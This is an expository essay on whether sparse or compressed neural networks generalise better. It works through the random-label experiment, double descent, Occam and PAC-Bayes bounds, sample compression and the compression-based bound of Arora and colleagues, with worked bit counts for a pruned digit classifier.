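# Sparse neural networks, compression and generalisation: what the experiments and the bounds show

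## Two questions about sparse networks and new data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples, such as photographs labelled with the right answer. In a sparse neural network, most of the weights are exactly zero. Engineers build sparse networks mainly to save memory and computing time, because a computer can skip multiplications by zero and doesn't have to store the zeros. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 300 papers in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* and reported that the methods of the time could shrink networks ten to a hundred times without significant loss of accuracy.

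They also made a stronger claim, that sparse networks generalise as well as the originals or better. To generalise is to do well on data not used in training. Theorists have pursued a similar-sounding idea, that if a trained network has a short description, one can prove a limit on how badly it will do on new data. Because both ideas link smallness with success on new data, evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. They need separate treatment, which requires a few definitions.

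### Weights, layers and pruning

Take a network that sorts small colour images into classes. The input is a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative result with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own matrix. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. With three layers, and leaving out some small additive terms, the whole function is

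f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)),

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices and σ is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs already has a million weights. Training usually starts from random weights, measures how wrong the scores are on a few examples at a time, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent.

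Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a million-weight layer with 900,000 zeros has a sparsity of 90%. A dense network has had no weights removed. Pruning removes weights by fixing them at zero, usually starting with those that have the smallest absolute values, and the remaining weights are then trained further. Pruning can also remove a whole unit from a layer, which sets a row or column of the weight matrix to zero.

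### Training error, test error and the gap

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training error is the share of training images that a network classifies wrongly. Test error is the share it classifies wrongly among the test images, which are kept out of training, and it estimates the error on new images from the same source. The estimate is much less reliable for images from a different source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

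Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, use "generalization error" for the gap between training and test error, while other writers use it for the test error itself. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the gap does not show how low either error is.

A network can have no gap between training and test error and still classify new images badly. If every weight in an image classifier is zero, which is as sparse as a network can be, every class gets the same score for any image. When ties go to the first class on the list, a CIFAR-10 classifier with these weights always answers "airplane". A tenth of the images in both the training and test sets are airplanes, so training and test error are both 90% and the gap is zero. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*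 (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on the same images that had zero training error and about 14% test error. Its gap was larger, at about 14 points, but it classified new images far more accurately.

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on test error, computed from the training data, that holds with a stated probability, often 95%. Most bounds are the training error plus an allowance for the gap between training and test error, and theorists try to make that allowance small. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing. A limit of 95% error is therefore vacuous on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90% error, but slightly informative on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 99.9%.

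### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory ties the allowance to the flexibility of the whole family of functions that a learning method can choose from. If the family can fit any labels, a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the chosen function will do well on new data. Neural networks become more flexible as they gain weights, so classical theory suggested that a network with far more weights than training examples would overfit, matching even the accidental patterns in those examples and doing badly on new ones.

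By the mid-2010s, practice had been contradicting this for years. One natural explanation was that training somehow confined networks to a small, well-behaved part of the family. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image in CIFAR-10. They replaced all the training labels with random ones, so the images could not help predict them, and left the training settings unchanged. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test set.

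On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The usual remedies for overfitting did not account for the difference either. Removing two of them, random cropping and a penalty on large weights, lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on true CIFAR-10 labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for any n examples with d input values each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels. The construction uses d weights to project the examples onto a line, n to place a threshold just below each projected point, and n to set the output. Each successive example along the line switches on one more unit, so the output weights can be solved for one after another. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in their experiment, this comes to 102,352 weights,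 about a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

Counting weights therefore cannot explain why these networks succeed. The two runs had the same weight count, architecture and training procedure, yet test error was 14% with the true labels and 90% with random ones. Any bound that depends only on those shared features must also hold for random labels, so it has to allow a gap of 90 points between training and test error, which makes it vacuous for the true labels too. A network can still do well without such a guarantee. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the classical guarantees cover the worst case over all possible sources of data, and a very flexible family of models can still do well on the sources people care about.

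The experiment does not rule out explanations, such as compressibility, that depend on the particular weights training finds on particular data. A network fitted to true labels might have a short description while one fitted to random labels does not, even though both started with the same one and a half million adjustable parameters.

The experiment also had intermediate versions, in which only some labels were random. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly every time, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. Wrong labels in the training data are called label noise, and researchers often add them on purpose. Zhang and colleagues gave each corrupted image a random class, which is the right one a tenth of the time, while other researchers always pick a wrong class.

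### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error first falls because the network becomes able to capture real patterns, then rises because it begins to fit accidents in the training data. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size it falls again, often below its first minimum. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one of their experiments, a network with a single hidden layer learned to classify 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, and the threshold was about 40,000 weights, one per image per class. They propose that a network at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, which must bend sharply to match every odd example, whereas a larger network has many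 ways to fit the same data and training tends to settle on a smooth one.

Label noise sharpens the peak in test error. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and found a clear peak when 15% of the training labels were wrong. With clean labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10, but there was still a peak on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

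*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the double descent curve generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that suitable regularisation (any measure that discourages overfitting) can remove it. The curve also occurs outside deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back some three decades and shows it in a linear model. Theorists can derive the curve exactly for simple models of this kind, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory as elusive. When a network is pruned, its test error therefore need not move in one direction as weights are removed. A related effect, sparse double descent, arises when sparsity varies instead of size.

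### Sparsity is one kind of compression among several

A compressed network has a shorter description than the trained network and gives nearly the same outputs. Pruning is one way to make one. The survey by Hoefler and colleagues lists five others, including smaller dense networks trained for the same task and schemes in which many connections share one value. Three methods matter most for the theory. The example below compares them on a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, stored at 32 bits each, and considers only storage, not whether the layer would still work well.

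Pruning the layer's 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix to 90% sparsity leaves 100,000 weights, plus a record of their positions. Quantisation keeps all million weights but stores each in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts storage to an eighth, and any zeros it produces are a by-product of rounding. A low-rank factorisation replaces the matrix with the product of two smaller ones. At rank 10 these are 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, with 20,000 entries in total, and their product usually has no zeros.

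To train in a low-dimensional subspace, one fixes the random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P before using any data, then adjusts only a short list of numbers w, which sets the weights to θ = θ₀ + Pw. A few thousand numbers may then be enough to specify a network with millions of weights, because anyone with the same random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P. Again, essentially every weight is non-zero.

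The best-known bounds use different compression methods. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, compress each layer with a linear-algebraic procedure rather than by deleting weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) starts from off-the-shelf compression tools, including pruning. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combine quantisation with subspace training, which they found more effective for their purpose than pruning. A theorem about compressed networks may therefore not be about sparse networks specifically.

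### The pruning question and the guarantee question

The pruning question is whether removing weights lowers a network's test error. Experiments can answer it without a theorem, by comparing test error before and after pruning at different sparsities and on different data. The guarantee question is mathematical. It is whether a trained network's compressibility implies a useful bound on its test error, and whether that bound explains why the network does well.

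A good bound on a pruned network's error does not show whether pruning helped, because the bound covers one network and the question compares two. Suppose a proof shows that a compressed network errs on at most 30% of new images, and its measured test error is 20%. The bound is correct and far from vacuous, but if the original network has a test error of 5%, compression did harm. Bounds can even rank networks in the wrong order. Lotfi and colleagues concede that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to do better on new data. The guarantee of Arora and colleagues has another limitation, which is that it covers the compressed network and not the original, whose success needed explaining.

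Successful pruning does not guarantee generalisation either. Suppose that pruning the Inception network from the random-label experiment to 90% sparsity lowers its test error. About 165,000 weights remain, which take up about 1.3 million bits at 8 bits each. The labels of all 50,000 training images take only about 166,000 bits. The pruned network is therefore large enough to store every label several times over, so its size alone cannot rule out that it merely encodes the training set. The compression argument would add nothing to what the test-error measurement already showed.

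A guarantee is easy to get from held-out data. With 10,000 test images, a standard inequality shows with 95% confidence that the error on new images is at most 1.2 points above the measured test error. That bound is far tighter than any that compression has produced for networks on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain why the network works. Arora and colleagues make the same point about their own field, and hope that theory will instead identify simple, measurable properties of good networks.

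Researchers still dispute whether compressibility is such a property. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that some researchers measure the compression of a network's weights and others that of its internal representations, and that it is unclear whether these are aspects of the same thing. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the more basic objection that no network is simple in itself, because the length of its description depends on the code, and switching codes can make the description of almost any chosen network short. A guarantee based on description length requires the code to be fixed before anyone sees the training data.

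## How a short description becomes a limit on test error

Suppose someone writes down a network before collecting any data, then tries it on m examples drawn independently from the same source as all future ones. Each answer behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a fixed probability. That probability is the test error, taken here as the error rate over the whole source. The share of wrong answers among the m examples will usually be close to it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, puts a figure on how close. With probability at least 1 − δ,

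test error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where δ is the accepted chance of an unrepresentative sample and the m examples serve as the training data. For m = 60,000 and δ = 5%, the allowance is half a percentage point. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. A network with a billion weights gets the same half point, provided nobody used the examples to choose it.

Training breaks that condition because it selects a network for doing well on those same examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

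### From one network to a list of candidates

The repair is to make the inequality hold for every candidate at once. Suppose there are M candidate networks, listed in advance. Allow each of them only a probability of δ/M of looking much better on the sample than it is. The chance that at least one of them does so is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. Statisticians call this step the union bound. Putting δ/M in place of δ gives

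test error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

and this holds for whichever candidate training picks, by whatever method. The price of a longer list grows slowly. With 60,000 examples, going from one candidate to a million raises the allowance from 0.5 points to 1.2.

Taking the logarithm doesn't help when the list contains every possible rule. Seldin's example is a rule that predicts, from a student's ID number, whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. With 2n students there are 2²ⁿ such rules, and at least one of them fits any sample of n students perfectly. Its predictions for students outside the sample are no better than guessing, so its expected error is at least 25%. The formula's allowance is at least √(ln 2), or 83 percentage points, so the bound is correct but useless, because guessing alone gives an error of 50%.

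### A code gives each network its own allowance

The argument above splits δ equally among the candidates, but any split works if we choose the shares before seeing the data and they add up to at most δ. Unequal shares allow an infinite list of candidates.

A code is a convenient way to set the shares. Each candidate gets a string of bits, and no string may be the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each description ends. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a prefix-free code. The Kraft inequality states that the sum of 2⁻ᴺ over all the strings in a prefix-free code, where N is the length of each string, is at most 1. For these four strings, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* proves the inequality with a fair coin, which is tossed until the results, recorded as 0s and 1s, match a string in the code.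 A given string of N bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴺ, and the probabilities of different outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

So a network with an N-bit description can have the share 2⁻ᴺδ. Since ln(1/(2⁻ᴺδ)) = N ln 2 + ln(1/δ), Hoeffding's inequality becomes

test error ≤ training error + √( (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

This is the description-length bound, often called the Occam bound because it favours short descriptions. The prefix-free requirement adds few bits. If the length of a description is known in advance, an ordinary code will do. Otherwise, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), a description of L bits needs at most about 2 log₂ L + 1 extra bits, or about 33 for a description of 74,000 bits.

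The square root is wasteful when a network makes no mistakes on the training data. A network with test error ε gets m independent examples all right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this equal to the share 2⁻ᴺδ and solving for ε gives

test error ≤ 1 − exp( −(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

If N ln 2 + ln(1/δ) is 1% of m, the square-root form allows a test error of 7.1% and this one allows 1.0%. For training errors above zero, Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses an inequality that covers the whole range:

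kl(training error, test error) ≤ (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

with kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). A computer finds the largest test error p that satisfies it. When q is zero, the answer is exactly the exponential formula.

Langford also shows that nobody can improve the Occam bound much without more information about the problem. He constructs a learning task in which each candidate reads a different input and the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, so each has a separate chance of a misleadingly low training error. In that task the bound fails almost as often as δ permits. If all the candidates were the same network, the half-point allowance for a single network would be enough. Real neural networks lie in between, since two networks that differ in the fifth decimal place of one weight make nearly the same mistakes.

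### A worked bit count

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) pruned LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, in *Compressibility and Generalization in Large-Scale Deep Learning*, an early version of the ImageNet-scale paper. They kept 1.5% of its 431,000 weights and stored each in 4 bits. The training set, MNIST, has 60,000 images in ten classes. Suppose the pruned network makes no training errors.

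About 6,465 weights remain, and at 4 bits each their values take about 25,900 bits. Recording which 6,465 of the 431,000 weights they are takes about 48,400 more, the base-2 logarithm of the binomial coefficient that counts the possible choices. The total is roughly 74,300 bits, so N ln 2 is about 51,500. Dividing by 60,000 gives 0.858, and 1 − exp(−0.858) is 0.576. The test error is therefore at most about 58%, with 95% confidence. The bound is not vacuous, since guessing would give 90%, but it is far above the test error of a good digit classifier, which is a few per cent or less.

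The confidence level barely affects the limit. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a billion raises ln(1/δ) from 3 to 21, which is small compared with 51,500. The count excludes the tables that translate the 4-bit codes into weights. With one table of sixteen 32-bit numbers for each of the network's four layers, including them adds about 2,000 bits and raises the limit by about one percentage point.

The positions take 7.5 bits per kept weight, nearly twice the 4 bits used for the values. With 4-bit values, positions take more bits than values once fewer than about 16% of the weights remain, and each further halving of the number of weights kept adds roughly one bit per kept weight. Coarser rounding therefore has limited effect. Even if each value took a single bit and the network still made no training errors, the limit would fall only to 47%. Zhou and colleagues got their limit of 46% for this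 network by using a shorter code for the positions and a correction for noise, which is discussed below with PAC-Bayes.

Removing more weights shortens the description, but eventually the network starts making mistakes on the training data. The training errors in this table are invented to show the trade-off, while the bit counts and limits are calculated from the formulas above.

| Weights kept | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Training error (assumed) | Limit on test error |
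|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86,200 | 123,400 | 0% | 91% |
| 1.5% | 25,900 | 48,400 | 0% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 8,600 | 19,600 | 3% | 36% |
| 0.2% | 3,400 | 9,000 | 20% | 46% |

The network with the lowest limit makes some training errors, because the 46,000 bits saved between the second and third rows lower the limit by more than three points of training error raise it. By the last row, the added errors outweigh the bits saved. Lotfi and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 when they varied the number of trainable values in their subspace method to find the lowest bound. Choosing the best row after seeing the results is valid if the description includes the number of kept weights, which takes about 19 bits.

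### What breaks when a condition fails

Langford describes independence as the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify. If the 60,000 images were 6,000 images each copied ten times, a network that was right about one copy would be right about all ten, so the sample would provide only as much evidence as 6,000 examples. With m = 6,000, the limit for the worked example rises from 58% to 99.98%. Near-duplicates, such as shifted or cropped versions of one photograph, cause a similar problem. The examples must also come from the source on which the network will be used. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on tweets. No bound computed from the newspaper text applies to the tweets.

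The requirement to fix the code before seeing the data is easy to break by accident. Take a network trained on random labels, with no training errors and 90% test error. After training, someone defines a new code in which the single bit 0 stands for this network. Then N is 1, and with 60,000 examples the formula gives a limit on test error below 0.01%, although the actual error is 90%. The limit is invalid because Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the network's share of δ does not depend on the sample, and here the sample determined which network received half of δ. *Understanding Machine Learning* treats the choice of a code as a weak form of committing to a prediction rule in advance, with the commitment spread over many rules. Any code is allowed if it is chosen before seeing the data.

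The same rule determines how many bits a pruning mask, the list of positions that stay non-zero, adds to the description. If pruning picks the largest weights after training, the mask depends on the training labels, and the description must include its 48,400 bits. If a random number generator picks the mask before anyone sees the data, the mask is part of the code and adds no bits. The worked example would then need only 25,900 bits, and its limit would be 26%, provided that the network could still fit the training data with connections placed at random. A mask that depends only on the random starting weights also adds no bits, and neither does one found on a separate dataset. Trying 1,024 random masks and keeping the best adds ten bits, enough to identify the chosen mask. Arora and colleagues' theorem similarly allows the compressed network to depend on a helper string of random numbers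 fixed in advance.

The loss, meaning the penalty for each answer, must have an upper limit. Counting errors satisfies this, since each answer scores 0 or 1. Networks usually train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer, which can be arbitrarily large. If a loss is one million on one example in a million and zero on all the others, its average is 1, but 94% of samples of 60,000 examples will not include the rare case and will have an average loss of 0. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) therefore states its Occam bound for a loss between 0 and some maximum, and the allowance grows with that maximum.

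The limit applies only to the network that the code describes, and the formula uses that network's training error. At 32 bits per weight, the original LeNet-5 takes 13.8 million bits, and for a description that long the formula gives a limit indistinguishable from 100%. Even if the original and pruned networks agree on every training image, the bound does not determine how often they agree on new ones.

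### PAC-Bayes and the bits that come back

The union bound adds a separate failure probability for each network, even when networks make almost identical mistakes, and this loosens the bound. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid much of this looseness by applying to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single one. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", an older label for guarantees of this kind, and "Bayes" refers to the method's use of a "prior" distribution P over networks. Like the code, P must be fixed before seeing the data. Training then yields a second distribution, Q, which may depend on the data in any way. For each new image, the classifier draws a fresh network from Q and uses its answer.

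The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. In the form that Seldin gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ).

For any function f of a network, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under P. The proof takes f to be m times the kl distance between a network's training and test errors. The expected value of the average of eᶠ under P, over random samples, is then at most 2√m. By Markov's inequality, the average itself is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Because this average doesn't depend on Q, the resulting bound holds for every Q at once, without a union bound. A standard simplification gives the square-root form.

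When the candidates come from a code, KL(Q‖P) is the average description length under Q minus the entropy of Q, with both measured in bits and the difference multiplied by ln 2. Entropy measures how widely Q is spread. Suppose 1,024 networks have descriptions of 74,300 bits each and equal training errors. Choosing uniformly at random among them has an entropy of ten bits, so the KL term is 74,290 bits instead of the 74,300 for a single network. Lotfi and colleagues explain this reduction in terms of sending messages. A sender who does not care which of the 1,024 networks arrives can use ten bits of another message to choose one. A receiver who can reconstruct the set can recover those ten bits from the choice, so sending the network takes ten fewer bits overall.

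Ten bits are trivial, but the saving can be large when the weights are real-valued. Let P give a weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q centre it on 1 with standard deviation σ. The divergence is then ln(1/σ) + σ²/2 nats, which is 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01 and 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1. If the random noise in each weight can be made ten times larger without raising training error, the saving is 3.3 bits per weight, or about 21,000 bits over the 6,465 weights of the worked example. The divergence grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero, so a single network with exact real-valued weights gets no guarantee this way. Zhou and colleagues combined this saving with a code for sparse networks, adding noise to the kept weights and recovering about a quarter of the compressed size.

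The guarantee then applies to the noisy classifier, not to the network at its centre. When Q is a single network, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that the PAC-Bayes bound is slightly looser than the Occam bound because it has an extra term, ln(2√m)/m, where m is the number of examples. This term is 0.0001 for 60,000 examples, but for 30 examples it is 0.08, which is large enough to matter.

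### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, a principle for choosing a model, predates these applications to neural networks. It favours the model with the smallest total of the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the version that matches the Occam bound, in which one chooses the rule with the lowest sum of training error and allowance.

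For the worked example, the principle and the bound agree closely. Listing 60,000 labels in ten classes takes log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits per label, or about 199,000 bits in total. The pruned network can be described in 74,300 bits and reproduces every label from the images. In the exponential formula, ignoring the small δ term, the limit falls below the 90% error of random guessing exactly when the description length N is less than m log₂ 10. A network with no training errors therefore gets a non-vacuous limit only if its description is shorter than the list of labels it reproduces. The 5% row of the table, at about 210,000 bits, fails this test, as would a network that merely stored the labels.

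Because it is hard to describe a large network's weights efficiently, Yang and colleagues use a prequential code instead. It transmits the training labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the blocks before it. The regret is the code's total length minus the bits that the fully trained network needs for the same labels. They prove that the expected regret is at least as large as a description length for the trained weights when training nearly fits the data and a further condition holds. They cannot check that further condition directly. Across 540 image networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap.

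Their limit on test error is much weaker evidence. For deterministic training it is always vacuous, because its prior must also cover every possible split of the data into training and test examples. The share of δ left for any one split is smaller than the chance that a random split puts only misclassified examples in the test set.

### Compressing the training set instead

Sample compression, an older theory, compresses the training set instead of the network. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced it in 1986 for learning methods whose result depends on only a few of the training examples. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with points in the plane, labelled positive if they lie inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The learner draws the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples. At most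 four examples determine this rectangle, one for each side, and anyone who has those four can redraw it and recover the labels of all the other training examples.

The guarantee again comes from a union bound, this time over the choice of examples to keep. Once that choice is fixed, the rectangle does not depend on the remaining examples, so those examples are a fair test. With 1,000 examples there are about 4 × 10¹⁰ ways to keep at most four, and the zero-error formula gives a test error of at most 2.7%. The rectangle's sides can be any real numbers, because the calculation does not require encoding them. A bounded number of examples can therefore pick out a rule from an infinite family, which a description of bounded length in bits cannot do because there are only finitely many such descriptions.

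Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the reverse question, whether every learnable family of yes-or-no rules has such a scheme. A family's flexibility is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Moran and Yehudayoff showed in 2016 that it is enough to keep a number of examples exponential in d. Cai and colleagues reduced this to a number close to d², with a proof that an AI system found autonomously. It is still not known whether a number proportional to d is enough.

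This does little for large neural networks. A network that can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 50,000 images belongs to a family with a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The limit on how many training images must be kept is then about 50,000², which is useless when there are only 50,000 of them.

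## The compression argument of Arora and colleagues, step by step

In the worked example of the pruned digit classifier, the limit came from compressing a particular network and counting the bits. Arora and colleagues instead measured a few properties of a trained network and calculated from them how far it can be compressed. They hoped those properties would also help explain why the network does well.

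### The framework

A classifier f gives each class y a score f(x)[y] for an input x. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is positive, the classifier is correct, and the larger the margin, the more the scores can shift before the answer changes.

Let S be the training set, with m examples, and let G be a family of simpler classifiers g_A, each specified by a list of numbers A. The classifier f is (γ, S)-compressible via G if some list A gives scores within γ of f's scores on every training input:

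|f(x)[y] − g_A(x)[y]| ≤ γ for all x in S and all classes y.

The definition places no condition on inputs outside S. Now suppose that A consists of q numbers, each with at most r possible values. If f is (γ, S)-compressible via this family, then with high probability over the draw of the training set some A satisfies

L₀(g_A) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O( √( q log r / m ) ).

On the left, L₀(g_A) is the test error of the compressed classifier. On the right, L̂_γ(f) is the share of training examples on which the original classifier has a margin of γ or less. This share equals the ordinary training error at γ = 0 and never falls as γ grows. The last term, the allowance, depends on the size of the compressed classifier, and the O notation omits a constant factor. The inequality does not include the test error of the original classifier.

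The proof applies the union bound to at most r^q candidates, a number whose logarithm is q ln r, and so limits the test error of every g_A in terms of its own training error. To replace that training error with something measured on f, Arora and colleagues argue that g_A correctly classifies every training example on which f has a margin above γ. This step is off by a factor of two, because the correct class's score can fall by γ while another class's score rises by γ, shrinking the margin by 2γ. The scores of f and g_A therefore need to agree to within γ/2, and this correction changes only constants.

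With 50,000 training examples and 8 bits per number (r = 256), the allowance is about 24 percentage points for a compressed classifier with 1,000 numbers and 74 percentage points for one with 10,000. If f has a margin of γ or less on 5% of the training images, the 1,000-number classifier has a test error of about 29% at most.

The family may also depend on the helper string, which can be of any length. The string adds nothing to the bound as long as it is fixed before anyone sees the data, like a pruning mask drawn at random in advance. One simple choice is the network's random starting weights. A then only has to encode the change in the weights during training, which is usually small.

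Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, point out a further advantage. Older methods require f to belong to a family of networks fixed before seeing the data, such as all networks with small weights. Here only the family of compressed classifiers has to be fixed in advance, so the compression procedure may measure f on the training set and use the results. If those measurements determine q, identifying the value of q adds a few bits, as the number of kept weights did in the worked example. Nobody has to carry out the compression, since the theorem only requires that a suitable A exists.

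### A linear classifier with a margin

A vector c with h coordinates and length 1 classifies an input x, also of length 1, by the sign of c·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The correct answer y is +1 or −1, and we suppose that y(c·x) ≥ γ for every training example.

The compression algorithm keeps each coordinate cᵢ of c independently with probability pᵢ = 8cᵢ²/γ² and otherwise sets it to zero. It replaces each coordinate it keeps with cᵢ/pᵢ, which is γ²/(8cᵢ). If pᵢ would exceed 1, it leaves cᵢ unchanged. The squares of the coordinates of c add up to 1, so the expected number of non-zero coordinates after compression is at most 8/γ². At γ = 0.1 this bound is 800, however many coordinates c has.

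The new vector ĉ equals c on average, because pᵢ × cᵢ/pᵢ = cᵢ. The variance of each new coordinate is cᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, which is at most cᵢ²/pᵢ = γ²/8. The coins are independent, so the variance of the score ĉ·x is the sum of these variances, each multiplied by xᵢ². Since the xᵢ² add up to 1, this sum is also at most γ²/8. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity differs from its average by t or more is at most its variance divided by t². The score therefore differs from its average by γ or more with probability at most 1/8, so any given training example is still classified correctly with probability at least 7/8.

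For 50,000 examples, this allows up to 6,250 failures on average, which is too many. Lowering the failure probability to η by tossing coins takes about 2/(ηγ²) coordinates, which is 10 million for η = 1/50,000. The problem is inputs concentrated on a few coordinates, because their scores depend on only a few coins. If c has a million coordinates of 0.001, each survives with probability 0.0008 and becomes 1.25 if it does. An input whose only non-zero coordinate is 1 should score 0.001, but it now scores either 0 or 1.25.

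The remedy is a helper string of k random vectors v₁, …, v_k, with coordinates drawn from a normal distribution before anyone sees the data. The compressed classifier is the list of k numbers zⱼ = vⱼ·c, from which anyone with the helper string can compute

ĉ = (1/k) (z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_k v_k).

Each term contributes (vⱼ·c)(vⱼ·x) to the score, and the average of this product is c·x. Every vⱼ mixes all the coordinates, so no input is especially likely to be scored badly, and the probability of an error of γ or more falls exponentially as k grows. Arora and colleagues take k = 16 ln(1/η)/γ². At γ = 0.1 and η = 1/50,000, that is about 17,000 numbers, compared with 10 million for the coin-flipping method. The vectors contain k × h random numbers, far more than c, so the method compresses c only if the helper string doesn't count towards the compressed size. Leaving out constants and logarithms,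 the allowance improves from (1/γ²m)^(1/3) to (1/γ²m)^(1/2), or from about 13 points to about 4.5 at γ = 0.1 and m = 50,000. Grønlund and colleagues use the same kind of random projection in a short proof of the strongest known bound for support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier.

The remedy also destroys the sparsity. Tossing coins left a vector with 800 non-zero coordinates, but the remedy produces a sum of dense random vectors, which is dense. Arora and colleagues extend this dense method to deep networks.

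They also take an idea about noise from this example. Adding independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate of c changes the score by a random amount with variance s², however many coordinates there are. A classifier with a large margin therefore tolerates noise, and it can also be compressed.

### Bounds built on products of norms

Earlier bounds for deep networks combined margins with the sizes of the weight matrices. A matrix W stretches different input directions by different factors, called its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The ratio ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² is the stable rank. A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others has a stable rank of 10. Adding a few tiny singular values raises its ordinary rank but hardly changes its stable rank.

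Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one bound of this type, and *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) contains another. For a network with d layers of width h, the allowance in the second is √(N/m), up to constants and logarithms, with

N = h d² ‖x‖² × (‖W₁‖₂² × … × ‖W_d‖₂²) × (sum of the layers' stable ranks) / γ²,

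where ‖x‖ is the length of the longest training input. The product of spectral norms limits how much the whole network can lengthen a vector, because replacing negative numbers with zero never lengthens one. Some such product has to accompany the margin. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant multiplies every margin by that constant without changing a single answer, so a bound that used the raw margin would not be valid. Norm products are still in use. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) reads the product as a measure of how sensitive the output is to the input.

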